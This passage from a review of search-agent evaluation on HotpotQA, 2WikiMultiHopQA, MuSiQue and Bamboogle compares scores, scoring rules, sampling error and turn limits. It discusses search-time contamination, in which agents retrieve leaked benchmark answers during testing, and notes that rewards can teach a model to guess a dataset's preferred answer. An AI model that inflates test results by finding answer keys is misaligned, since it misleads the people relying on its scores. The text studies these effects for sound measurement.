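A 3B agent in 2026 thus matched or beat a 7B agent from a year earlier on all four sets. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 10.6 points over the 3B Search-R1 across all seven sets, but SAPO itself accounts for less than half of that. When they retrained Search-R1 with an F1 reward and their own settings, its average rose from 33.6 to 38.8. SAPO averaged 42.9 under the same conditions, 4.1 points higher. The advantage also shrinks with model size. At 14B, SAPO averaged 49.5 and the best Search-R1 model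 from 2025 averaged 47.9.

All of these models are small, so the table shows progress in training methods but little about how the most capable agents perform. The 400-question test from Xi and colleagues comes closest to testing large models. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, scored 46 on HotpotQA, 64 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 29 on MuSiQue and 74 on Bamboogle. The 3B SAPO agent matched o3 on HotpotQA but scored far lower on the other three. SAPO's training included HotpotQA questions, so the agent had learned how answers in that dataset are worded, while o3 had to guess.

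### How much the set-up changes the score

Even three papers that look alike differ on most of the settings that matter.

| Setting | Search-R1 | ReSearch | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions and HotpotQA |
| Reward | EM | F1, with 0.1 for format alone | F1 |
| Passages per search | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Limit per question | 4 actions | None given | 5 search turns |
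| Scoring | EM | EM and LLM judge | EM |

The choice of score has the largest effect. ReSearch's 7B model gets 43.5 on HotpotQA under EM and 63.6 from an LLM judge. That 20-point difference is larger than its EM lead over a single search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the two scores are only 7 points apart, probably because many answers are "yes", "no" or a name copied from the question. Another option is to count an answer as correct if its F1 passes a threshold, but even a threshold of 0.8 would mark the wrong Earl of Exeter as correct.

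Liu and colleagues tested on the same four datasets but searched with Google, which returned ten results per query. Their 14B agent scored 69.8 EM on 2WikiMultiHopQA, far above any score in the tables here. It used both a newer underlying model and a different search tool, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

A change of test can also lower an agent's score. Xi and colleagues ran a later 7B version of Search-R1 and recorded 22 on HotpotQA and 6 on MuSiQue. Jin and colleagues had reported 38.6 and 16.2 for a 7B model trained with the same algorithm. Both drops are a little too large for the small sample alone to explain. The later version may be weaker on these questions, or it may have scored lower because the prompt differed from the one used in its training.

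### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If an agent answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Questions | Example | Margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | HotpotQA in the test by Xi and colleagues | ±14 points |
| 125 | Bamboogle | ±9 points |
| 200 | A small sample from a larger dataset | ±7 points |
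| 2,417 | MuSiQue development set | ±2 points |
| 12,576 | 2WikiMultiHopQA development set | ±1 point |

The margin of error for a difference between two agents is wider if they answered separate samples. It is about 12 points with 125 questions each and 10 points with 200. When both agents answer the same questions, the difference depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 30 such questions on Bamboogle, and the better agent gets 18 right and the other gets 12. The lead is 4.8 points, with a margin of about 8.5. The Bamboogle scores of the 7B versions of Search-R1 and ReSearch differ by one question.

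Papers often average the datasets with equal weight, which gives the smallest one, Bamboogle, a lot of influence. Each of its 125 questions moves a four-dataset average as much as 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Liu and colleagues average five runs of each test, which evens out the randomness in the agent's behavior but doesn't widen the range of questions tested.

Scores also vary between training runs, even when the test set is large. Jin and colleagues trained four 7B versions of Search-R1, using PPO or GRPO on two forms of the same model. The four versions scored between 29.7 and 41.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so a new method that beats one of them by five points might score below another.

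### Can an agent read four pages in four turns?

Bridge-comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and many of MuSiQue's four-hop questions each require four pages. Whether four actions are enough depends first on how the software counts them. In Jin and colleagues' published algorithm, the final answer counts as an action, which leaves three searches. But two of their example runs contain four searches followed by an answer, so the software seems to allow an answer after the fourth action.

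The published runs suggest that the agent's limit of four searches may be too low for looking up two films and then their two directors. That would take four searches if every one worked, or perhaps three if one query named both films. But when asked which profession Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow have in common, the agent used all four searches on the two men. It began by searching for both at once, then needed three more searches to settle on "musician".

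A failed search does more harm on MuSiQue because the searches usually have to happen in order. If an agent is limited to four searches, one failure prevents it from completing a four-hop chain, unless it remembers one of the facts or finds two in a single passage. One of the agents in *Track, Rank, Crack* took 11 turns to answer the four-hop question about *Mingus Plays Piano*.

The limit may lower scores on bridge-comparison questions less than this suggests, because an agent that runs out of searches can still guess.

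A higher limit on turns requires room for more text and can make training unstable. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 500 tokens for each response and 500 for each set of results, within a total of 4,096, so four full turns nearly fill the space. Xi and colleagues found that a model trained with a limit of ten turns improved faster at first than one with a limit of five, but its training later collapsed. They solved this by starting with a low limit and raising it in stages. They also found that both trained and untrained models did better when allowed more turns at test time.

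The staged limit raised the 7B agent's overall score from 34.0 to 38.25, or 17 more correct answers out of 400. Judging by the likely size of each sample, only about three of those were on multi-hop questions. The other 14 or so were on single-hop sets such as Natural Questions, which don't require a chain of searches, so longer chains can't explain those gains. The agent may have become better at rewording failed queries, which is useful for any question.

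A limit of four turns is therefore reasonable for two-page questions, because it leaves room for one or two failed searches. On four-page questions, the score measures how often an agent makes no mistakes, so a low score doesn't show that the agent would fail to follow the chain if it had more turns.

### Measuring the search itself

The number of searches per question is the easiest process measure to collect. It rose during training for both Search-R1 and ReSearch, which shows that the models learned to use the tool, but not that they used it well. In one failed run, the Search-R1 agent had to name the director of a film starring Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in the television series *Bonanza*. It correctly identified the actor as Ray Teal, sent the same query twice in a row, then added the director Sam Peckinpah to its next query without any evidence and gave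 his name as the answer. This run used four searches, the same number as the successful run about Jericho and Barlow.

A more informative measure is whether the agent retrieved the supporting pages. Researchers can report the average share of pages found or, more strictly, the share of questions for which the agent found all of them:

full-evidence rate = questions with every supporting page retrieved / all questions

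When passages are only 100 words long, a search can return one from the right page that lacks the needed fact. Another Search-R1 run compares the ages of Jed Hoyer, a baseball executive, and John William Henry II. The agent twice retrieved a passage from Hoyer's page about his early career and marriage. The printed text doesn't include his birth date, but the agent then gave it as December 7, 1973, probably from memory, and answered correctly. A check of page titles would count this search as successful because it found both pages.

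The measure also wrongly counts evidence as missing when an agent finds the fact on a page that the dataset doesn't list. The safest check is whether the retrieved text states each required fact, although that takes a human reader or another language model.

Accuracy per search combines the answer with its cost:

accuracy per search = EM score / average number of searches

Score per search can be very misleading when models already know some of the answers. An agent that answered some questions correctly from memory and never searched would have an infinite score per search. In the HotpotQA results from Han and colleagues, the agent trained with Search-R1-v0.3 scored 19.0 with 0.53 searches per question, or 36 points per search. The DAVID-GRPO agent scored 24.8 with 3.05 searches, or 8 points per search. The first agent is more than four times as efficient by this measure, but it found all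 the necessary pages far less often.

Subtracting a closed-book score first removes the credit for memory:

gain per search = (EM with search − closed-book EM) / average number of searches

If we use the 12.9 EM of the agent that never searched as an approximate closed-book score, the gains become about 11.5 and 3.9 points per search. The agent that searches less still gains more per search, because the first search tends to help with the easiest questions. A fair comparison would give both agents the same number of searches, or plot each agent's accuracy as its search limit increases.

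Liu and colleagues tried to judge search quality more directly. They point out that a run that finds the answer through a few precise queries can earn the same reward as one that finds it after a series of detours. In their method, a language model compares runs on the same question and writes general rules for good searching, such as stopping once the evidence is sufficient. In a separate call, the model uses those rules to compare later runs, and the result adds a small bonus to the reward. This raised average judge accuracy by 2.0 to 4.2 points over ordinary GRPO, depending on model size.

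The software keeps a rule only if runs that follow it tend to get higher F1 scores, so the rules aren't an independent measure of search quality. It could drop a good search habit, such as checking a second source, if that habit doesn't improve the answers in this dataset.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

All of these measures of accuracy depend on the reference answer, and most questions have only one. Jin and colleagues list a failure in which their agent was asked for the title of Weezer's debut studio album, which contained the hit "Buddy Holly". The agent found a passage describing a self-titled album "often referred to as" *The Blue Album*. It answered "Weezer", which is the album's actual title, and scored zero because the reference answer is the nickname, "The Blue Album".

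An LLM judge might accept "Weezer", since both names refer to the same album. A judge helps less when a question has two different correct answers. The reference answer to the *Bonanza* question is Louis King, but Cochran and Teal also both appear in *The Best Years of Our Lives* (1946), which William Wyler directed. Their parts are small, so whether they "starred" in it is debatable. An agent that found this film could reasonably answer "William Wyler", but EM, F1 and a judge that follows the reference would all mark that answer wrong. Chen and colleagues' judge prompt can take a list of acceptable answers, but this solves the problem only if the list is complete.

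The same fault can cause training to reward the wrong behavior. An agent that guesses "Louis King" gets full reward, while one that follows a valid route to William Wyler gets none, and the update makes each of its queries less likely. Over many such questions, a model could learn to predict which of several correct answers the dataset's builders chose.

One remedy is to list every valid answer and score a response as a set of answers. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are valid, and recall is the share of valid answers that it gave. Summit Entertainment had three founders, so an agent that named only two of them would get a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. Naming people who weren't founders would lower its precision.

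The hard part is finding the missing answers. If several agent runs agree on an answer that isn't in the reference, it is worth checking. But agents can share a mistake, so someone still has to confirm that the sources support each new answer. Finding missing answers matters more when searches are limited, because an agent that stops at the first valid answer can't know that the dataset lists a different one.

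## The same questions on the live web, where answers may be posted

A commercial search engine gives an agent far more pages, and newer ones, than a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Some of those pages may be copies of the test dataset. A live-web score can therefore be too low if the reference answers are out of date, or too high if the agent finds the dataset's answers online.

### What a commercial search engine changes

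In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B agent on the live web. Each search returned the titles, addresses and snippets of ten pages. A snippet may leave out the needed fact, so the agent could also send pages to a second model. This model read each page in segments from the top and skipped the rest if the opening looked irrelevant. Some sites blocked the crawler or sent it irrelevant text. To save money and make fewer calls to the search engine, the software reused stored results when an agent repeated a query within seven days.

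With a fixed corpus, a researcher can repeat a search and get the same passages in the same order. A commercial engine's results fluctuate, and in *InfoDeepSeek*, Xi, Lin and colleagues (2025) also point to changing page content and dead links. They argue that nobody can specify in advance which pages an agent should find on the web. That rules out the full-evidence rate, which requires a list of those pages. Their test instead gives a model the agent's top few pieces of evidence and checks whether the model can answer from them.

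Sites other than Wikipedia can also remove a hop, since 2WikiMultiHopQA's string checks covered only Wikipedia summaries. If a film database or fan site lists Wally Van's films and birthplace on a single page, the *Rough Going* question needs only one hop.

### Outdated reference answers

HotpotQA's questions come from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, and some of the facts behind them will have changed, just as Wikipedia now lists a different distributor for *La La Land*. Birth dates and the directors of old films rarely change, while spouses, employers, company owners and record holders often do. Wikipedia's editors also correct mistakes, but reference answers based on the old text stay wrong.

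Zheng and colleagues used a language model to remove time-sensitive questions, such as who currently runs Apple, from their training data. They describe no such filter for their test questions, which they drew at random from the development sets. Xi, Lin and colleagues wrote new questions for the live web and accepted only those whose answers shouldn't change. None of the live-web studies discussed here counted the outdated answers in the Wikipedia datasets, so the effect of those answers on scores is unknown.

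The 2018 copy can have the opposite problem of being too old for some questions. An example question in the 2WikiMultiHopQA paper includes the film *Tenet*, which came out in 2020. One way to measure both problems is to run the same agent on an old and a new copy of Wikipedia, then check by hand the questions it answers differently.

### Scores with live search

Zhang (2025), in *Agent-as-Tool*, tested a two-model system on all four multi-hop datasets with live search. A planner, Qwen 2.5 7B, selects the next question. GPT-4o-mini then searches the web and returns a summary, so the planner does not receive the raw results. Zhang trained only the planner, on 180 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and allowed up to ten rounds of searching per question.

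The table lists exact match first and then cover exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no search | 20.0 / 27.2 | 22.6 / 25.4 | 4.8 / 9.0 | 17.6 / 26.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one web search | 32.6 / 52.8 | 27.2 / 40.2 | 14.0 / 18.0 | 29.6 / 42.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini with web search | 32.4 / 59.4 | 35.0 / 69.4 | 16.0 / 29.4 | 51.2 / 62.4 |
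| Search-R1 with web search | 47.2 / 64.2 | 52.4 / 68.0 | 20.8 / 28.6 | 58.4 / 72.0 |
| Agent-as-Tool | 37.2 / 57.4 | 44.6 / 70.0 | 18.4 / 29.8 | 63.2 / 75.2 |

Zhang emphasizes the result on Bamboogle, where Agent-as-Tool beat Search-R1 by 4.8 points, or six questions. Search-R1 had the higher exact match score on the other three datasets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, GPT-4o-mini with web search scored within a point of the full system on cover exact match, so the trained planner seems to have done little there except shorten the answers.

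Cover exact match can also mark wrong answers to either-or questions as correct. An answer such as "Film A came out before Film B" contains the reference answer whichever film is correct.

*Beyond Ten Turns* (2025) compares the two settings more directly by testing the same agents with both a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a web search engine and browser. All six agents had learned to search using fixed or local text. The test used 1,000 questions from each of the three large datasets and all 125 from Bamboogle, and an LLM judge scored the answers. Each cell shows the local score followed by the web score.

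| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B | 60.8 → 62.8 | 58.1 → 64.8 | 27.1 → 25.4 | 58.4 → 73.6 |
| R1-Searcher 7B | 61.0 → 61.6 | 67.1 → 69.4 | 27.3 → 25.3 | 56.0 → 72.0 |
| ASearcher 7B | 67.6 → 67.1 | 77.6 → 75.5 | 32.6 → 30.7 | 60.0 → 76.0 |
| Search-R1 14B | 58.9 → 58.6 | 49.8 → 53.8 | 25.7 → 26.9 | 51.2 → 75.2 |
| ASearcher 14B | 71.0 → 70.5 | 79.1 → 79.8 | 34.6 → 33.8 | 64.8 → 80.8 |
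| Search-R1 32B | 64.0 → 64.2 | 67.5 → 69.3 | 32.9 → 30.8 | 61.6 → 81.6 |

The web made almost no difference on HotpotQA or MuSiQue, but it raised every agent's Bamboogle score by at least 15 points. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar gap and attributed it to Bamboogle questions that need knowledge from outside Wikipedia. But a better search of Wikipedia seems to be enough to produce most of the gain, judging by the results for R1-Searcher. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, it scored 51.8 F1 on Bamboogle with the local copy and 62.8 on the open web. A version described by Zheng and colleagues, which restricts each Bing query to Wikipedia and summarizes the top three pages, scored 64.8, though the two papers' set-ups also differ in other ways.

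Scores on this dataset depend on the quality of the search tool. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) tested three trained agents with several search tools. Their average exact match score on Bamboogle was 27.7 with keyword search over the 2018 Wikipedia, 42.9 with dense retrieval over the same text and 52.8 with Google.

Google doesn't always help this much. In *Search-E1* (2026), a 3B agent trained and tested with Google averaged 38.9 exact match over the four datasets, against 38.2 for one trained and tested with Wikipedia. A 15-point gain on Bamboogle alone would have raised that average by almost 4 points. The Google agent read only titles, addresses and snippets, which may be why it gained so little.

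Papers sometimes put results from both conditions in one table. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) compares agents that search a local Wikipedia with two that it describes as relying on Google. One of these, ReSearch, used a 2018 Wikipedia in its original paper. On Bamboogle, the choice of search source could easily affect scores more than the training method does.

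### Three levels of search-time contamination

Search-time contamination occurs when a search during the test returns the test's own questions or answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for it in three Perplexity search agents by checking whether the agents retrieved any address belonging to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. They did on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, and about 1% of those in SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 points, which amounts to only about half a point on HLE as a whole.

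A URL alone doesn't show whether the page contained the answer, and answers can appear on many other sites. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three levels of contamination. The hypothetical cases in the table use the question "Where was the director of film Rough Going born?"

| Level | How the study detected it | Hypothetical case |
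|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata: the results include a link to a benchmark or a site that often hosts test questions | Matching addresses against a list of sites and keywords | A search for the film returns a link with "2WikiMultihopQA" in its address |
| Question context: a page contains the question or its specific context, but not the answer | Measuring the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question, relative to the question's length | A page prints the question and names the two articles behind it, *Rough Going* and Wally Van |
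| Explicit answer: a page contains both the question and its answer | Asking a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether the page has the exact question paired with the correct answer | A page prints the question followed by "New Hyde Park, New York" |

In the second case, the agent doesn't have to work out the bridge entity, so it needs to make only the last hop. In the third, it doesn't need to make any hops.

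The first detector uses very broad keywords, including "question" and "test", so it could flag an ordinary medical page about a blood test. The answer detector is more reliable. When people checked its decisions on one benchmark, it had found 83% of the leaks with no false alarms. On another, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real.

Both stricter definitions would need changes for Wikipedia questions. Wang and colleagues count finding the article behind a question as context leakage, but a multi-hop search test requires finding that article. Measuring shared text would also cause false alarms, because thousands of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions share a template. A page with a question about the birthplace of some other film's director would match about two-thirds of the *Rough Going* question.

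### How often answers leaked and how much they helped

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records every search and page visit. They used six sets of medical or biological questions, nearly all multiple choice. The percentages of questions below come from the paper's counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | With a suspicious link | With a leaked answer | Score without search | Score with search |
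|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 30% | 7.7% | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% | 28.5 | 40.6 |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% | 73.2 | 76.2 |

The paper's headline finding is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from the HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8 overall but 20.8 on those without a suspicious link. The two scores cover different sets of questions, which may not be equally hard. The detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most 2 points.

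The possible effect is clearer on MedMCQA, where the agent answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly and about 85% of the others. The leaks added about 2 points to the overall score if the agent would otherwise have scored 85% on the leaked questions too, and about 5 points if it would have scored only 72.5%, as it did without search. Either way, most of the 15-point gain from searching would still be genuine. Rerunning the leaked questions with the leaking pages blocked would give a firmer estimate.

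The step-by-step records show agents using the leaked answers. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time before it opened a page with the answer and 79% of the time on the next turn. The first figure is too low because the researchers counted a turn with no answer as wrong. Finding suspicious links or question context did not consistently help. The agent did worse on MedMCQA questions where it found the context without the answer (62%) than where it found only a suspicious link (84%), perhaps because it searched for the exact wording of questions it found difficult.

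The researchers also tried three commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for nine and Valyu for none. Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so the leaks can have added very little to its score, because a leaked answer helps only when the agent would otherwise have been wrong.

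Valyu, which seems to favor curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, did much worse on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. The paper's appendix reports leaks on 65 of 100 questions, but the main text gives the rate as 78%. So an agent that avoids the open web can still find the answers if the collection it searches contains them.

### Whether the Wikipedia datasets are affected

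Neither study of contamination tested HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue or Bamboogle, but it is reasonable to infer that they are at risk too, because the questions and answers in the development sets, which most search tests use, have been public in plain text for years. An agent that enters the whole question as its query is particularly likely to find a copy.

An agent that breaks the question into steps is less likely to come across a posted answer. A search for "Rough Going director" has few words in common with the dataset entry and should mostly return pages about the film. The risk also depends on the search tool. In 2025, Han, Mankikar and colleagues found that agents using Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own search tools almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, but Wang and colleagues later found that Gemini reached leaked answers on other sites.

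The comparison in *Beyond Ten Turns* offers some indirect evidence that those agents didn't often find answer keys on the web. Frequent leaks should have raised their HotpotQA and MuSiQue scores, which barely changed, although noisier search results could have hidden a small benefit. Leaked answers could account for some of the large gain on Bamboogle, but the result from the Wikipedia-only version of R1-Searcher suggests that they weren't the main cause. These agents were small and searched relatively little, whereas a newer agent that opens dozens of pages has more chances to come across a copy of the answers.

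### Blocking, auditing, hiding and freezing

Blocking known dataset sites is the easiest remedy. It keeps tests on Wikipedia questions mostly realistic, because an agent rarely needs a site like Hugging Face to look up facts such as a film director's birthplace. But a blocklist can't cover every blog, paper or mirror that reprints a question. Han, Mankikar and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, but that could be because the filter removed useful pages as well as leaked answers. The filter also relied on page dates, which are sometimes missing.

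A stricter version limits the search to Wikipedia, as R1-Searcher does with Bing. This should exclude nearly all copies of the datasets while keeping a commercial engine's ranking and up-to-date pages. However, the agent no longer has to judge sources of uneven quality, and its results can still change from week to week.

Auditing checks for leaks after the agent has run, without blocking any pages beforehand. Software can search everything the agent read for the exact question, then pass likely matches to a language model or a person. This requires complete records, which many commercial agents don't provide. It also costs money. The judge model accounted for $221 of the $858 that Wang and colleagues spent on their experiments. After finding a leak, the tester has to rerun the question with the page blocked or report the score with and without that question. Dropping leaked questions changes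 the mix of easy and hard ones.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that every score must come with such an audit. Whether an agent finds a posted answer during a test depends on the agent, its tools and the state of the web that day, so a dataset's creators can't certify in advance that a run will be clean. The paper proposes a short disclosure form on which "unknown" is an acceptable entry.

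Encrypting questions or requiring registration to download them works best before a dataset becomes public. It is too late for the existing Wikipedia questions, and new ones can leak even with these protections. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and HLE both require registration, but other people have uploaded open copies. Some of them removed the marker string meant to help AI developers exclude the questions from training data.

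Using the hidden test sets of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA would keep the answers out of public copies, but only the maintainers could score a run. Outsiders couldn't check which of an agent's apparent mistakes were due to errors in the reference answers. New private questions have the same drawback. They also don't stay entirely private, since a live agent sends its queries to a search company and published logs can reveal the questions.

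The most repeatable option is a fixed corpus. In *SimpleWikiSearch*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) built one from the June 2026 English Wikipedia, with about 7.2 million articles. Its passages are much longer than the 100-word ones in the 2018 copy, and an agent can open a whole article. The software combines keyword and dense search and allows up to 20 rounds per question. Xiong and Zhang tested models on all of Bamboogle and 300 questions from each of the other datasets, and used an LLM to judge the answers.

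| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 71.3 | 86.3 | 33.7 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | 90.7 | 44.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.7 | 90.3 | 58.3 | 92.8 |

A 4B model thus scored about as well on Bamboogle as the 7B agents in *Beyond Ten Turns* did on the web, and it had no access to other sites. It is a newer model, so the search tool may not fully explain its score.

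Freezing the collection removes the blocked pages, unreliable sites and changing results that make web search difficult. BrowseComp-Plus makes a similar tradeoff by using a fixed set of web pages. A new copy of Wikipedia also brings back the problem of outdated answers, because the reference answers still date from 2017 to 2022. Xiong and Zhang accept alternative names where a dataset lists them, but other names for the old answer don't help when the fact has changed.

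## LiveBrowseComp and invented worlds: separating search from memory

One MuSiQue question asks which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of *Valotte*. A search agent is supposed to find that Julian Lennon recorded *Valotte*, and then that McCartney wrote "Hey Jude" for him. Both facts are on Wikipedia, which is in language models' training data, so an agent may be able to answer before its first search. An agent that searches only to confirm "Hey Jude" scores the same as one that found the answer by searching.

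### Closed-book scores in 2025 and 2026

The simplest check is a closed-book test. Fang, Sun and colleagues ran one on nine models in *LastingBench* (2025). *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on refining search queries, gives closed-book scores for GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions from each dataset, and for GPT-5 on MuSiQue. Ming and colleagues tested GLM-5.1, a 2026 model, on 500 questions from each dataset. The table shows exact match scores out of 100.

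| Model | Tested by | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fang and colleagues | 26 | 24 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fang and colleagues | 39 | 33 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | Fang and colleagues | 41 | 35 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | *Hi-Q* | 29.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | *Hi-Q* | – | – | 25.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Ming and colleagues | 44.2 | 54.6 | 37.2 |

Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Zhang's live-web study recorded 4.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B on MuSiQue, about half the figure here. The scoring rule may explain some of the difference. When Fang and colleagues supplied the documents, Phi-4 got 63 EM but 23 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Under the standard definitions, F1 can't be lower than EM, because every exact match has an F1 of 1. They probably used a looser EM, perhaps counting any answer that contains the reference as correct.

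GLM-5.1's score of 54.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA includes lucky guesses on comparison questions. MuSiQue has no comparison questions, so the model's score of 37.2 there is a better indication of how much it can answer from memory. The leading models of late 2026 can probably answer more.

A closed-book score also makes it possible to estimate how much searching added. If the agent keeps every answer it already knew, then:

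share of unknown questions solved by searching = (score with search − closed-book score) / (100 − closed-book score)

With the LLM-Wiki search system, GLM-5.1 scored 63.4 EM on MuSiQue, 71.0 on HotpotQA and 85.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. By this formula, it solved 42%, 48% and 68% of the questions it had failed without documents. The true shares are higher if searching made the model abandon some correct answers, and lower if it guessed some answers correctly on the second attempt. Searching all of Wikipedia could give quite different shares.

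### Memorized questions and known facts

Fang and colleagues interpret closed-book success as a sign that models memorized parts of the datasets. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) draws a similar conclusion. Without retrieval, a DeepSeek model answered 36.65% of its 3,869 test questions, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's score to overlap between its training data and the tests. They chose Qwen3-32B to write the final answers so that the answers would depend more on what the search agent found.

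That was a sensible choice whatever the cause, but a correct answer doesn't show that a model was trained on the question. A model can learn separately that Julian Lennon recorded *Valotte* and that McCartney wrote "Hey Jude" for him, and combine the two facts for the first time during the test. Repairing a dataset by writing new questions about the same facts would keep a model from reusing memorized answers, but not from answering with facts it learned in training.

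To look for memorized wording, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions without changing their meaning, then gave them to the models with the usual documents. On HotpotQA, seven of nine models scored 3 to 12 points lower on the rephrased questions. Results on 2WikiMultiHopQA were mixed, with Qwen3-8B falling from 83 to 50, GPT-4o staying at 72, and Phi-4 rising from 63 to 80. GPT-4o and Phi-4 had the highest closed-book scores on that dataset, so their success without documents doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording. Such large changes in both directions suggest that rephrasing also affected how hard the questions were or how the models phrased their answers.

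The team then rewrote the key evidence to contradict the real facts, for example by changing "Dubai" to "Mars", and changed the correct answers to match. GPT-4o's score fell from 69 to 45 on HotpotQA and from 72 to 55 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of that drop must come from models answering from memory instead of from the text. But a careful reader might also distrust a passage that puts a city's landmarks on Mars, especially if other passages still give the real location.

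The team rewrote 81% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions in this way, but that figure is a poor measure of how many had leaked. The published procedure flags a question whenever the detecting model gets the rephrased version wrong, even if it couldn't answer the original either, so it probably counted some questions as leaked just because they were hard.

*DeepStress* (2026) applies a similar idea to search agents. A simulated search tool returned only documents with the wrong facts, yet the agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly. The researchers concluded that anyone who evaluates search agents on HotpotQA should also report their score without search.

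MuSiQue would allow a more direct test of memorization, because it records the single-hop questions behind each multi-hop one. A tester could ask a model each single-hop question separately, without documents. If the model can name the artist who recorded *Valotte* and the song McCartney wrote for Julian Lennon, it could have answered the full question by combining those facts. If it often answers full questions correctly but fails one of their hops, it is more likely to have memorized the answers, though shortcuts or lucky guesses could produce the same result.

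### Searching to confirm a guess

Memory can also affect what an agent searches for. When GPT-5 refined its queries in the *Hi-Q* experiments, it often included bridge entities that no search had returned. On the *Valotte* question, an agent that did this would skip the first hop, looking up who recorded *Valotte*, and search directly for McCartney's song for Julian Lennon. It would still retrieve a page that supports the answer.

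*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this behavior on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 web questions with hard-to-find answers. It first gave each model four attempts per question without any tools, counting a question as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4%. This method can overstate a model's average accuracy on a single attempt, which for MiniMax could be anywhere from 11% to 44.5%, depending on how consistently it gave the right answers.

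In the second test, agents searched a fixed collection from which the researchers had removed every document supporting the answer, leaving misleading and irrelevant ones. Across six models, the average score fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with this search, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers argue that a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer when its searches found nothing useful.

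The two conditions also used different prompts. The closed-book instructions were to commit to a best educated guess, while the default search instructions were to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that drops an unsupported guess is following the search instructions, and many users would want it to. The result therefore shows that agents often discard correct answers they can't confirm, but not that they are bad at finding new ones.

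Finally, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries contained information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When an agent retrieved supporting evidence, it used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

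*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) shows that retrieval still matters. The study compared six agents on 830 questions. On 366 of these, some agents retrieved the necessary evidence and others didn't. Those that retrieved it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Agents in this test almost never succeeded on memory alone, but a remembered answer may have helped them write the query that found the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from skill at searching.

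### Questions about the last 90 days

A model can't start from a remembered guess if the answer depends on something that happened after its training. LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions written by people, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test.

The facts come from six regularly updated databases covering news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Software first discards events that older information could have revealed. It then discards well-known ones, because developers sometimes update models with major news. It favors films with few votes and no box-office revenue. A last filter removes answers that could still change, such as league standings.

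A trained annotator researches one of the remaining events and writes a question with several clues and one short answer. One event was the March 2026 release of an eight-minute film called *Where do I go from Here?* The question describes a film about diaspora and the search for home, with a director who also plays the lead and two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting method that starts from zero each cycle. An agent has to recognize zero-based budgeting, find the company and then the film.

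Other people check each question in three ways:

- They follow the annotator's evidence and look for other valid answers. To help them, four models with search tools each attempt the question eight times.
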